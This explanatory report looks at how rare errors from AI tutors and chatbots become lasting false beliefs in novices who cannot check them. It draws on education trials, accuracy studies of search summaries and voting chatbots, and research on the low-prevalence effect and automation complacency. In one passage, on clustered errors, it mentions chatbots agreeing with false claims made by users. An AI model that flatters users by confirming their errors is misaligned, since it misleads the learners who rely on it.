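# How rare AI errors become lasting false beliefs in users who cannot check them

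## What counts as a rare error, a novice and a lasting false belief

AI chatbots and AI tutors answer questions on almost any subject. Most of their answers are right, but a person who is new to the subject often cannot identify the few that are wrong, and may go on believing something false long after the conversation. Most of the direct evidence on how this happens comes from education, much of it from courses in statistics and mathematics.

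A mock exam at the University of Munich in January 2024 gives a clear example. Seventy students on an introductory statistics course worked through 38 exercises online, and GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, wrote feedback on their answers. In eight pieces of feedback, GPT-4 explained an ordinal variable as if it were nominal. An ordinal variable has ordered categories, such as "disagree, neutral, agree", while a nominal variable has categories with no order, such as eye colour. The explanations read well, and a beginner who did not yet know the difference could not have found the mistake by reading more carefully.

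In *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?*, Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025) checked all 2,389 pieces of feedback from that exam and found at least one error in 167 of them, or about 7%. The errors varied widely. Ten students correctly wrote that people spend 0.3021 euros more on holidays for each extra euro of income, and GPT-4 marked them wrong because the model solution said "30 cents". Most students would quickly see through that and be no more than annoyed. The muddled account of ordinal variables is more worrying, because it belongs with the convincing explanations that, as the researchers put it, "silently" introduce wrong concepts. An accuracy figure of 93% counts both mistakes equally.

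Accuracy also leaves out what happens after the answer appears. *New sources of inaccuracy*, a conceptual framework for studying false AI output, separates a supply side, where systems produce errors, from a demand side, where people take them up. Accuracy belongs to the supply side. Two people can use the same chatbot, with the same accuracy, and form very different numbers of false beliefs because one asks a question a month and the other asks forty a day, or because only one knows the subject.

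### From an error to a lasting belief

Estimating false beliefs from a system's accuracy requires four quantities. Exposure, n, is the number of messages or answers that one user receives in a stated period, such as a school year. The error rate, ε (epsilon), is the share of them that contain a factual or conceptual mistake. A system that is right 99% of the time has an error rate of 1%, as long as both figures use the same unit. The unit matters because many of a tutor's messages contain only a question or encouragement, so the error rate per message will usually be lower than the error rate per explanation.

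The measured error rate also depends on what counts as a mistake. Herklotz and colleagues flagged anything that might mislead or confuse a first-term student, including stray English words in German sentences, and a narrower definition would have given them a rate below 7%. Errors are "rare" here if a user can read many answers in a row without meeting one, even if the user meets several in a year. The term has no fixed threshold.

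The adoption share, a, is the share of errors encountered that leave the user believing the false claim immediately afterwards. It already excludes errors the user noticed, so the calculation needs no separate term for noticing. The persistence share, p, is the share of those beliefs that the user still holds at a stated later date, the others having been lost to forgetting or ordinary correction. A lasting false belief is one that came from an AI answer and that the user still holds on that date. The term means little without a date, because far more beliefs will survive a week than ten years.

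Some false beliefs last a very long time. The National Research Council's *Science Teaching Reconsidered* (1997), an American handbook for science teachers, reprints the recollection of a writer named Blackburn, whose geography teacher told the class that the Gulf Stream is simply the Mississippi River, floating across the Atlantic to Norway. Blackburn learned this and didn't think about it again until the subject came up among colleagues several decades later, when half a second's thought was enough to see that it was wrong. The belief had lasted because nobody had ever asked about it, not because Blackburn had defended it against evidence.

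Multiplying the four quantities gives the average number of lasting false beliefs per user over the period:

expected number per user = n × ε × a × p

If any one of the parts is close to zero, the result will be small unless exposure is very large. The parts also have to describe the same people and the same answers, which is harder to arrange than it looks. In the Munich data, 137 of the 167 faulty pieces of feedback concerned exercises that the student had got wrong. The feedback was faulty for about 11% of wrong answers and under 3% of right ones. The errors therefore mostly affected students who were struggling with the exercise, and an adoption share taken from average students would probably be too low for them.

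This calculation excludes harmful errors that leave no lasting false belief. A traveller who gets the wrong departure time from a chatbot misses the train and learns the truth on the platform. The damage comes from one action and depends on how much that train mattered. The student who thinks that ordinal categories have no order may have no trouble for a year, then pick the wrong method to analyse a survey for a thesis, and will still hold the belief when the next survey comes. One answer can do both kinds of damage, but only the lasting belief counts towards n × ε × a × p.

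### Who is a novice

A novice is a user who does not know enough about a subject to judge whether an answer about it is right. Expertise in other subjects does not count, so a heart surgeon who asks about inheritance tax is a novice. Most adults are novices in most of the subjects they ask about.

Novices have trouble checking an answer because the knowledge that would expose an error is the knowledge they asked for. A student who could see that the explanation of ordinal variables was wrong would not have needed it. The student could still open a textbook, ask a teacher, or try the explanation on an example with a known answer. But these checks take time, and the student must first suspect this answer out of dozens. Checking every answer would take about as much work as learning the subject from the textbook.

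Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, tested this with a statistics chatbot with deliberate errors built in. Most participants struggled to detect the errors, even though they could use reading materials and the Internet. Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), the account from Li's university, puts learners' chance of successfully reporting an error at about 15%, despite a small cash bonus for doing so. Some participants checked an answer only when it conflicted with something they already knew. This works tolerably well for experts, but novices know little that an answer could conflict with.

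*Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025), a study of AI assistants in computer science courses, notes that learners who are already confused find errors especially hard to detect. Confusion is also a common reason for asking an assistant in the first place.

Knowing in general that chatbots make mistakes does not help a novice much either. *Conversational AI as a Catalyst for Informal Learning* (Terzimehić, Bühler and Kasneci, 2025) surveyed 776 people in Germany, recruited through an online panel, in February 2025. Of these, 678 used AI chatbots or similar tools for everyday learning, and about 70% of those learners used them to get explanations. Misinformation was the challenge they chose most often from a list, with 68% selecting it. They knew that some answers were wrong but had no way to tell which ones. They still kept asking,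 which is reasonable enough when most answers are right.

### Wrong facts, wrong procedures and misconceptions

A false belief can be a single wrong fact, a wrong way of doing something, or a wrong idea that many other beliefs depend on. These differ in how far they spread and what it takes to remove them.

A wrong fact can be stated in one sentence. *Two Kinds and Four Sub-Types of Misconceived Knowledge* (Chi, 2013) gives the example that the heart re-oxygenates blood. The learner knows that some organ does this but names the wrong one. A teacher can contradict such a belief directly, and Chi reports that learners often then revise it.

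A wrong procedure produces wrong answers in a regular way. In *Rules and Principles in Cognitive Diagnosis*, Langley, Wogulis and Ohlsson (1989) list the most common wrong procedures in children's subtraction. The most frequent is taking the smaller digit from the larger in every column, even when the smaller digit is on top, so that 81 − 38 comes out as 57. Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, call a systematic error like this a "bug", to distinguish it from a slip, where the child meant to do something else. An observer who knows a child's bug can predict which problems the child will get wrong and the exact answers the child will give. The faulty method gives the correct result on problems that need no borrowing, such as 345 − 211, so a child can get a whole page of these right and still have the bug.

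Bugs can start without a false statement. Brown and VanLehn think that children invent many of them when they get stuck halfway through a procedure. They also cite other researchers' suggestion that children who borrow in every column may have seen a run of examples in which borrowing was always necessary. These children would have drawn a false rule from correct examples. An error rate counts only mistaken answers, so it misses cases like this.

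A misconception is a false idea that organises how a person understands a subject. (The National Research Council also applies the word to isolated wrong facts.) About half of the participants in Chi's studies of the circulatory system thought that blood travels in a single loop, from the heart to the body and back, with the heart supplying the oxygen. The parts of this picture support one another, and people who hold it give consistent wrong answers to many questions. They can also fit correct information into it. When told that the right side of the heart pumps blood to the lungs, they may assume that the blood delivers oxygen there, as it does everywhere else, and notice no conflict.

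Other misconceptions put a thing in the wrong category. Chi argues that directly contradicting them does not correct them. For example, people who believe that a thrown ball contains a force gain little from hearing that it contains no force, or a different one, because force is not something an object can contain.

A single AI answer can easily give someone one false sentence, though it seems unlikely to give them a whole mental model of, say, the circulation of the blood. But some false sentences affect many later judgements. For example, it is false that a "statistically significant" result has less than a 5% likelihood of being due to chance. The test assumes that chance alone is at work and calculates how often chance would then produce a result at least this extreme, so it cannot also give the probability that chance was responsible. A student who accepts the false version will apply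 it to the studies they read afterwards, so one wrong fact soon has the same effect as a misconception.

### Teachers and textbooks also err

That statement about chance is common in print. *Failing Grade* (Cassidy, Dimova and colleagues, 2019) examined 30 introductory psychology textbooks, including the best-selling ones in the United States and Canada. Of the 28 that defined or explained statistical significance, 25 got it wrong, mostly in exactly this way. The paper also cites a 2002 study by Haller and Krauss in which 80% of methodology instructors made at least one error about the meaning of the underlying statistic. Students who misunderstand significance may therefore be accurately remembering what their books and lecturers taught them. The Gulf Stream story also began with a teacher. The objection that AI tutors sometimes leave students with false beliefs therefore applies to textbooks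 and teachers too.

AI tutors also remove false beliefs. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM team and the mathematics platform Eedi report a randomised trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British schools. Pupils who made a mistake received a written hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with Google's tutoring model LearnLM. Pupils resolved the misconception 95.4% of the time with LearnLM, 94.9% with a human tutor and 86.8% with a hint. "Resolved" meant getting at least one of the follow-up questions right, which random guessing would achieve about two-thirds of the time, so the difference between chats and hints is more informative than the scores themselves. Human tutors also checked every LearnLM message before it was sent, though they found only five factual errors in 3,617 drafts, and the model had notes on the misconception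 behind each wrong answer. A pupil alone with a general chatbot has neither the checks nor the notes. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) also reports that an AI tutor guided learners with little prior knowledge to resolve 64% of the errors they made while practising.

Writers disagree about what an AI tutor should be compared with. *Can LLMs be personal tutors?*, an essay from the British assessment company No More Marking, accepts that people make many mistakes, but argues that banks of questions and answers should be compared with proofread textbooks, since publishers have had centuries to get rid of errors. This is a fair point about misprints and wrong answer keys. It is weaker for explanations, because a proofreader will not catch a mistake that they share with the author, and the psychology textbooks suggest how often that happens. Herklotz and colleagues instead compare AI feedback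 with no individual feedback, which they say is the realistic alternative in a course of 300 students.

A chatbot's mistakes can be harder to find and correct than a textbook's. Every reader of a textbook sees the same sentence, so a single reviewer can find the mistake and a new edition can correct it for everyone. A wrong explanation in a chat may exist only in one student's conversation, where no teacher sees it.

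On balance, the case for AI tutors is strong enough that n × ε × a × p alone cannot settle whether to use one. This gross figure counts the false beliefs that AI answers add but not the ones they remove. A school deciding whether to use a tutor needs both counts, for the tutor and for whatever it would use instead. The gross figure still matters to the individual learner, because a good explanation of variance does not correct a bad one of ordinal variables. A student can be left with a mistake that somebody has to find, even if the tutor does far more good than harm.

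## How many errors one user meets

The number of errors a user meets depends on how much AI output they read and how often it is wrong. Published error rates for AI systems range from about one message in 700 to more than one answer in three. The lowest rate comes from the LearnLM and Eedi trial in British schools, where conditions strongly favoured accuracy: the model was trained for teaching, the mathematics questions had definite answers, and there were notes on the likely reason for each pupil's mistake.

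### The LearnLM and Eedi trial

The trial ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025, in classes that used Eedi's website for about an hour a week. Pupils got help whenever they answered the first question of a short unit incorrectly. For 91 pupils the help was always a hint, and for the other 74 it was a chat. The site randomly assigned each chat session to a human tutor or LearnLM. The 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, approved 74.4% of LearnLM's drafts unchanged and edited or replaced the rest.

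When pupils then tried the same question again, 93.0% got it right after help from LearnLM, 91.2% after help from a human tutor and 65.4% after a hint. The first question of the next unit, on a new topic, was a harder test. The success rates on it were 66.2% with LearnLM, 60.7% with a human tutor and 56.2% with a hint, compared with 69.0% for pupils who had needed no help on the previous unit. LearnLM's lead of 5.5 points over the human tutors has a 95% interval from −1.4 to +12.4, so the two may well be equally good. The evidence for its lead over the hints is much stronger.

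These results are for AI tutoring in which a teacher removed the mistakes. They show that LearnLM's explanations were useful, but not how its errors would have affected pupils who read them.

The count of errors comes from a review after the trial, in which tutors rechecked the LearnLM drafts they had edited or rewritten. They flagged five with factual errors, all printed in an appendix to *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*. One draft contained a question about whether the pupil was saying that the highest common factor of 6 and 9 is 2, and the tutor changed the 2 to a 3. Another had the Chinese word for "triangle" in an English sentence. The other three misstated the pupil's answer or a detail of the problem. For example, one gave a pupil's answer as "certain" when the pupil had picked "impossible".

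Pupils know which option they clicked, so a mistake about that will probably puzzle them more than mislead them. Only the message about the highest common factor seems likely to leave a pupil with a false belief about mathematics, and even that was a question about what the pupil thought. The five errors may therefore overstate the number of false beliefs.

The count of five may also be too low, because the review covered only the 926 drafts that tutors had changed. It left out any errors that tutors missed in the 2,691 drafts they approved, so the rate of 0.14% (five out of all 3,617 drafts) is a minimum. If one in 500 of the approved drafts contained a missed error, the true rate would be about double. Experienced teachers checking school mathematics probably missed little, but most of them named supporting several pupils at once as LearnLM's most useful feature, which suggests that they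 did not spend long on each draft.

The definition of an error was narrow too. Tutors edited about 310 drafts, a third of those they changed, to improve "factual or contextual clarity". Many of those drafts were surely harmless. In one, a tutor replaced a question about what subtracting 0 from 20 means with a plainer one about how many students were in the class. But Herklotz and colleagues, who counted anything that might confuse a first-term student, would probably have flagged some of the 310. If all of them counted as errors, the rate would be nearly 9%. So part of the gap between LearnLM's 0.14% and the 7% in Munich comes from how the researchers defined an error.

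A second, larger trial started in spring 2026. Eedi's *Launched* describes 1,525 pupils in ten schools over 12 weeks, with two versions of the AI tutor, a human tutor and a group using ready-made material. Eedi promised results for summer 2026 but does not appear to have published any by early December. The results are unlikely to establish the error rate, because a human again checked every AI message and the registered outcomes include no count of errors. The trial's registration, Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), lists test scores and misconceptions resolved among those outcomes.

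### From one message to a school year

In No More Marking's *Maybe LLM tutors might be able to work*, Daisy Christodoulou estimates that a pupil who used an AI tutor with a 0.14% error rate in every maths lesson would meet about 12 errors a year. She assumes that the pupil reads about 50 messages a lesson, with five lessons a week for 35 weeks, which comes to 8,750 messages. The low error rate impressed her, but she still thought 12 errors enough to worry about.

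Because the rate is based on only five errors, its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.045% to 0.32%, or between 4 and 28 errors a year. The interval allows for chance in the sample but not for errors that the tutors overlooked. The number of errors also varies by chance from pupil to pupil. If the average really is 12 and errors occur at random, about 95% of pupils will meet between 6 and 19.

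The figure of 50 messages a lesson is a guess, and the number of errors a pupil meets depends heavily on it. In the trial, LearnLM wrote 3,617 drafts for 74 pupils, or about 49 each over seven weeks, and it handled roughly half of the chats. A pupil who had LearnLM every time would have seen about 14 messages a week. At that rate, a pupil would see around 500 messages and 0.7 errors in a 35-week year, so many pupils would meet none. Christodoulou's pupil uses the tutor five times as often and has much longer conversations. The trial's level of use is realistic for a tool that appears only after a wrong answer, and Christodoulou's is realistic for a chatbot that a pupil works with all lesson.

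The chance of meeting at least one error needs a different calculation. The chance that one message is sound is 1 − ε. If errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one message makes a mistake in the next neither more nor less likely, the chance that all n messages are sound is (1 − ε) multiplied by itself n times. So:

chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − ε)^n

At an error rate of 0.14% per message, a pupil has about a 7% chance of meeting at least one error in a lesson of 50 messages, and about a 30% chance in a week of 250. After 500 messages, or two weeks, the chance is about even. Heavy users will therefore probably meet an error early in the autumn term, and only about one pupil in 200,000 would get through all 8,750 messages without one.

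### When errors come in clusters

Errors are probably not independent. A model that gets a topic wrong is likely to repeat the error whenever the topic comes up. An early mistake also stays in the conversation, where later messages can build on it. Some errors begin with the user, when a chatbot agrees with a false claim the user has made.

Clustering doesn't change the expected number of errors, which is still n × ε, but it concentrates them in fewer people and fewer lessons. Suppose Christodoulou's tutor makes errors in only one lesson in a hundred, but gets seven of that lesson's 50 messages wrong. The average is still about 12 errors a year, but the chance of meeting an error in any given lesson drops from 7% to 1%, and about one pupil in six meets no errors all year. The others meet errors seven at a time, and all seven may be about one topic, such as fractions, which is a different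 problem from seven unrelated errors over seven months.

If errors cluster, the LearnLM figure is also less certain, because the 3,617 drafts came from conversations with just 74 pupils. The effective sample would be smaller than 3,617, and the true interval would be wider than 0.045% to 0.32%. The supervised trial was also poorly suited to detecting clusters because, as one reader commented under Christodoulou's essay, a tutor who corrects each message stops mistakes from piling up.

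Another kind of test gives good evidence that errors cluster. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, each made up of an original and three close variants. Each model answered every question six times. On a single try, the best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time. The researchers then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, for 16 correct answers out of 16. The average for the same five models was 85.8%.

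Single-try accuracy makes models look more reliable than they are. If 16 pupils each asked a chatbot some version of the same easy question, at least one of them would get a wrong answer for about one question in seven, even from a model that is 97% accurate.

If each answer had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, all 16 would be right only 61% of the time, well below the observed 85.8%. The models get every answer right in most families and make their mistakes in the rest. Users who ask about those remaining families therefore face a much higher error rate than average, while other users see almost no errors.

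These results don't show how often models make errors in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, and the models had no search or other tools. More than half of the questions involve images, and errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

Models can fail more often in longer conversations. *SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models as tutors in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The rate of "pedagogical harm", the paper's term for bad tutoring, rose from 17.7% in single exchanges to 77.8% in longer dialogues. Neither number is an error rate in the sense used here, because pedagogical harm includes giving away a correct answer too soon. The researchers also wrote the longer dialogues so that the student pushes the tutor step by step towards a failure. Even so, the increase is a reason not to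 apply an error rate from single questions to the fortieth message of a long chat.

### Less controlled uses

Most people who ask an AI system questions have no teacher reading the answers first. The largest such use may be Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of its search results. The AI company Oumi checked these summaries on 4,326 searches at the request of the *New York Times*. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Star's reprint of the newspaper's report, states that 85% were correct in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved to a newer model. The report added that, with more than five trillion Google searches a year, this error rate meant tens of millions of wrong answers every hour.

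That last number is shaky. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is about 51 million. But one has to assume that every search produces an AI Overview, even when someone types in a bank's name to find its website, and that ordinary searches are as hard as the test. Oumi used SimpleQA, a set of factual questions from OpenAI. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* explains that the set contains only questions that at least one AI model had failed beforehand. Google objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes of its own and "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching". Oumi also used an AI model to mark the answers, and that model can be wrong too. The same search can also produce a correct summary one moment and a wrong one seconds later.

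Google's objections are reasonable, but they don't include a better figure. The real error rate on everyday searches is probably below 9%, but it is unclear how far below. Someone who reads ten AI Overviews a day would meet an error almost daily if the rate were 9%, and about every ten days if it were 1%. Oumi also did not test whether people would have found better answers in the ordinary search results, a question raised in The Decoder.

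The 91% figure also doesn't measure how easily a reader could check an answer. In February, 56% of the correct answers linked to pages that did not fully support them, up from 37% in October.

Error rates can be much higher in a specialised subject. *Researchers created a chatbot to help teach a university law class*, by Armin Alimardani and Emma Jane of the University of Wollongong, describes a 2023 trial of SmartTest, a chatbot based on GPT-4, in a criminal law course. The trial had five rounds, each with about 35 students, and teachers supplied the questions and model answers. In the three rounds where students worked through invented cases, such as whether the accused was guilty of theft, between 40% and 54% of conversations contained at least one piece of wrong or misleading feedback. With simple short-answer questions, between 6% and 27% did.

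These percentages are per conversation, while LearnLM's 0.14% is per message, so the two can't be compared directly. Running the formula for at least one error backwards gives a rough conversion. If a conversation contained, for illustration, ten pieces of feedback, a 40% to 54% chance of at least one error would mean an error rate of about 5% to 7.5% per piece, which is close to what Herklotz and colleagues found with GPT-4 in statistics.

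Both studies used a model that is now old. Alimardani and Jane later replayed conversations in which SmartTest had given poor feedback, using newer models such as GPT-4.5 from 2025, but these did not do consistently better. The test was hard because it used only cases that had already gone wrong, and newer models have since overtaken GPT-4.5. Late-2026 models may no longer fail half of law conversations, but that would need to be checked.

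More recent figures come from tests of seven chatbots on questions about how, when and where to vote, which the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned in the weeks before the American midterm elections of November 2026. McQue (2026) reported the findings for the American broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of October's answers were wrong or out of date. The errors in 5.9% of all answers could lead a voter to, for example, miss a deadline or turn up on the wrong day.

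The error rate depended more on the chatbot than on the question. About a third of Claude's answers were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Anthropic, Claude's maker, said some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit reported similar results on the ordinary website. Most people use only one chatbot, so hardly anyone faces the average error rate of 13.9%. A Claude user who asked five of the questions would have met about 1.7 errors on average, compared with 0.5 for a ChatGPT user who asked the same five.

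Voters ask few questions about voting, but the answers have a high error rate. At the average rate, a voter who asks five questions can expect 0.7 errors, as many as a pupil would meet in a year of using LearnLM at the pace of the Eedi trial.

Broader questions about elections produced more errors. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which the company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Longer answers have more chances to contain an error, so this figure is not directly comparable with results from a test of short answers about deadlines. The States United Democracy Center, an American organisation that works on elections, examined nearly 1,000 AI answers from late 2025 and early 2026 and found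 that fewer than half directed voters to their state's official election website.

The table lists these rates. The last column gives the number of messages, answers or conversations after which a user has a 50% chance of having met at least one error, if errors are independent.

| Source | Setting | Unit | Share with an error | Even chance of an error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* | School maths, LearnLM, 2025 | Message | 0.14% (a floor) | About 500 |
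| Herklotz and colleagues | University statistics, GPT-4, 2024 | Piece of feedback | 7% | About 10 |
| The Star | Google's AI Overviews on hard factual questions, February 2026 | Answer | 9% | About 7 |
| Bot Mutiny | Voting logistics, seven chatbots, October 2026 | Answer | 13.9% | About 5 |
| Bloomberg Government | Election questions, four chatbots, 2026 | Answer | Nearly 36% | About 2 |
| University of Wollongong | Criminal law, short questions, 2023 | Conversation | 6–27% | 2 to 11 |
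| University of Wollongong | Criminal law, invented cases, 2023 | Conversation | 40–54% | 1 or 2 |

The rows differ in subject, model, year and definition of an error, so the table does not rank AI systems. It does show that readers can infer little about a general chatbot from the LearnLM figure.

### Teachers and textbooks

Christodoulou writes that there is no reliable data on how often human teachers make basic errors in class. She guesses that one error per thousand "messages" would not be a crazy estimate for an average teacher, which would put teachers about level with LearnLM. The Eedi trial could have tested this, since its human tutors typed their messages on the same site, but the researchers did not report the tutors' error rate.

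Christodoulou puts the error rate of textbooks and older tutoring software close to zero, especially from the second edition on. The psychology textbooks that misdescribed statistical significance suggest that the true rate is higher. But Cassidy and colleagues checked only how textbooks explained one notoriously difficult idea, so their result does not give an error rate per page either.

Kelly and colleagues measured people, though not teachers. Four people attempted each original question with pen and paper, and the researchers threw out every question that fewer than three of them could solve. Even after this filtering, 90.8% of people's answers to the original questions in the final benchmark were right, a lower score than the best models achieved on the full set. People therefore make plenty of mistakes on easy questions, but a volunteer answering a question about a picture is a poor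 stand-in for an experienced teacher explaining a familiar topic such as fractions.

A tutor also needs more than accuracy to teach well. *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* (Cambridge University Press & Assessment, 1 December 2026) reports that AI maths teaching was "largely accurate" but less effective than one-to-one human tuition.

Measuring how many errors teachers make in class would not be hard. Researchers could record a few hundred ordinary lessons and have specialists check the transcripts, much as Herklotz and colleagues checked GPT-4's feedback. Until somebody does this, a school can estimate how many errors an AI tutor will add, but it can't compare that with the number its pupils already hear from their teachers.

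## Why novices do not notice the errors

An error does little lasting harm if the user spots it, but beginners often don't. In the statistics chatbot study by Li and colleagues, learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting a planted error, despite the textbook, the search engine and the cash bonus.

The 177 participants, who were college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems on a site that resembled an online course platform like Coursera. They could ask the chatbot for help at any time, and every reply had a button underneath for reporting a problem.

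These conditions made errors easier to detect than they would be for a student at home, who has no report button as a reminder that the answer may be wrong and is not paid for finding mistakes. Even so, the errors hurt participants' results. Stevens News reports average accuracy on the practice problems of 25% to 30% for participants who met errors, compared with 60% to 66% on the same problems for those who met none. Undetected errors also lowered self-efficacy, a learner's belief that they can do the work. Some learners apparently concluded that they were bad at statistics when the chatbot was at fault.

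The study was a quasi-experiment, so the researchers did not assign people to groups entirely at random. Other differences between the groups may explain part of the 35-percentage-point gap, but probably not all of it.

Some participants may have suspected an error but felt too unsure to press the button, or did not bother, so the share who noticed is probably above 15%. The accuracy figures suggest a rough upper limit of about 45%. This assumes that participants who noticed an error did as well as those who met none, and that everyone else got the problem wrong. If some of the others got it right anyway, the share who noticed is lower. Accuracy also measures only whether participants used the wrong information, not whether they believed it, which matters when these figures serve as an adoption share.

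Even experts miss many errors. *EduPanel* (2026) tested an AI system that rates teaching videos. Experts reviewed AI ratings, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts disagreed with 44% of the wrong ratings and 10% of the correct ones. They caught 55% of the errors when ratings were off by four points, but only 29% when they were off by two. Rating a lesson is partly a matter of opinion, so experts should catch a false statement about statistics more easily.

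### Why learners accepted the answers

Some of Li's participants checked only the answers that clashed with what they already knew. Others assumed that the chatbot knew better than they did, especially when the topic was new to them. Li thinks that fluent, confident writing encourages this assumption. Participants who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors more often. A follow-up paper, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), cites earlier work in which learners also missed errors because they were overloaded or put short-term gains first.

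Non-native English speakers and people with little experience of chatbots were less likely to report errors. Accuracy on the practice problems fell most among women and among participants who knew the least statistics.

Li suggests that teachers might hold the chatbot back until students have learned the basics. That would probably help students catch errors, but they would not have the chatbot when they most want an explanation.

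### When every answer is wrong

Another experiment, presented at the same 2025 conference, seems to point the other way. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups, all of which worked on twelve mathematics problems. One group received accurate AI feedback, another received feedback with errors half the time, a third received feedback with errors every time, and the last received none. Learners answered the same test questions before and after each lesson.

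Learners whose feedback always contained errors improved significantly more than those who had no feedback, as did learners whose feedback was always accurate. The group with constant errors also spent longer on the problems and felt more confused. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed something was wrong, so they spent more time on the feedback and thought harder about the mathematics. Herklotz and colleagues similarly say that their statistics students might learn from an error if they were confident enough to recognise it.

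This explanation does not apply well to rare errors, because it depends on learners becoming suspicious. Someone who gets twelve faulty messages in a row has twelve chances to notice an error, and one obvious mistake is a reason to check the next message more carefully. At LearnLM's minimum error rate of 0.14%, only about one in 60 twelve-message sessions would contain any error.

The group that saw errors half the time is more informative about ordinary use, and Steinbach and colleagues report no significant learning gain in that group. Perhaps the accurate messages made the faulty ones more believable. But each group had only about 63 learners, so the lack of a significant gain does not prove that nobody learned anything.

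Another possible explanation for the gains is that the group with constant errors learned from the correct steps, since feedback that contains an error can still be mostly right. The experiment also measured learning soon after the lesson, so it does not show what these learners believed a month later. However, learners who already knew more mathematics were better at recognising inaccurate feedback, which agrees with Li's result.

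### Why rare errors are harder to catch

Psychologists have studied rare targets mostly in visual search, where people look for something such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, in which Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

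A searcher can miss a target because they can't tell it from its surroundings, or because they see something suspicious but want more evidence before reporting it. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to separate these two causes. Rarity had no significant effect on people's ability to tell targets from non-targets, but it made them much more willing to answer that nothing was there. The shift was 1.8 standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.8 large. Small studies tended to find the biggest shifts, so the true average may be lower. Radiologists and security officers did not differ reliably from novices.

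A novice using a chatbot probably lacks the knowledge to recognise an error and has learned from hundreds of good answers not to expect one. If an explanation seems odd, it is sensible for them to guess that they have misunderstood it, and with a reliable chatbot they are nearly always right.

The comparison with visual search has limits. In many of the experiments, people learned after every image whether they had been right, and Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in those experiments than in ones without feedback. Chatbot users seldom get such feedback unless they do something like run code. In some sorting tasks without feedback, the shift is even reversed, and people start to count borderline cases as targets when targets become rarer. A chatbot user could in principle become fussier in the same way. But people in search experiments know that they are looking for something, whereas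 a student reading an explanation of variance is trying to understand variance, and looking for errors is at best a second task.

Novices may also miss errors because their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and concluded that mind wandering was the main reason people missed the rare targets. Telling people to concentrate is unlikely to be enough. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to help people find rare targets, including making them slow down and having them work in pairs. Only one worked, which was adding short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback. This fits Steinbach's finding that learners benefited when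 every message was faulty. But the bursts also produced more false alarms, which for a chatbot user would mean rejecting more correct answers.

### Complacency with reliable systems

Research has found a similar problem in people who supervise automated systems. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* defines complacency as checking an automated system less than one should, so that failures go unnoticed. It is more likely when the system is highly reliable. In one experiment, people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, though they still did worse than people who performed the task by hand. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reports that operators of aviation systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the possibility of an error.

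The evidence is mixed on whether people miss errors because reliable machines make their minds wander. In *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, 16 volunteers from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA supervised an automated system whose reliability varied. The researchers expected more mind wandering when reliability was high, but found no difference. With so few participants, they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

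People may also stop checking because it no longer seems worth the time. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes models in which people look at information when its expected value justifies the effort of getting it. Suppose that checking an AI answer takes two minutes and always reveals any error. At the 7% error rate in Munich, a student would find about one error per half hour of checking. At LearnLM's 0.14%, finding one would take about 24 hours, so a student could reasonably give up checking.

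The error rate and the share of errors that users adopt may not be independent. If a company cuts its chatbot's error rate by a factor of ten, users will also trust the chatbot more and check it less, so the number of lasting false beliefs may fall by less than a factor of ten. It would still fall unless the share of errors adopted rose tenfold, which is impossible if that share is already above 10%.

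### Errors a learner can see

Some errors are much easier to notice than others. *EduWild* (2026), a study of classroom chatbots, distinguishes marking a right answer wrong from accepting a wrong one, such as confirming a pupil's answer that 7 × 8 is 54. A pupil who has just worked out the right answer has some reason to object when it is marked wrong, but a pupil who answered 54 has no reason to object when the chatbot accepts it.

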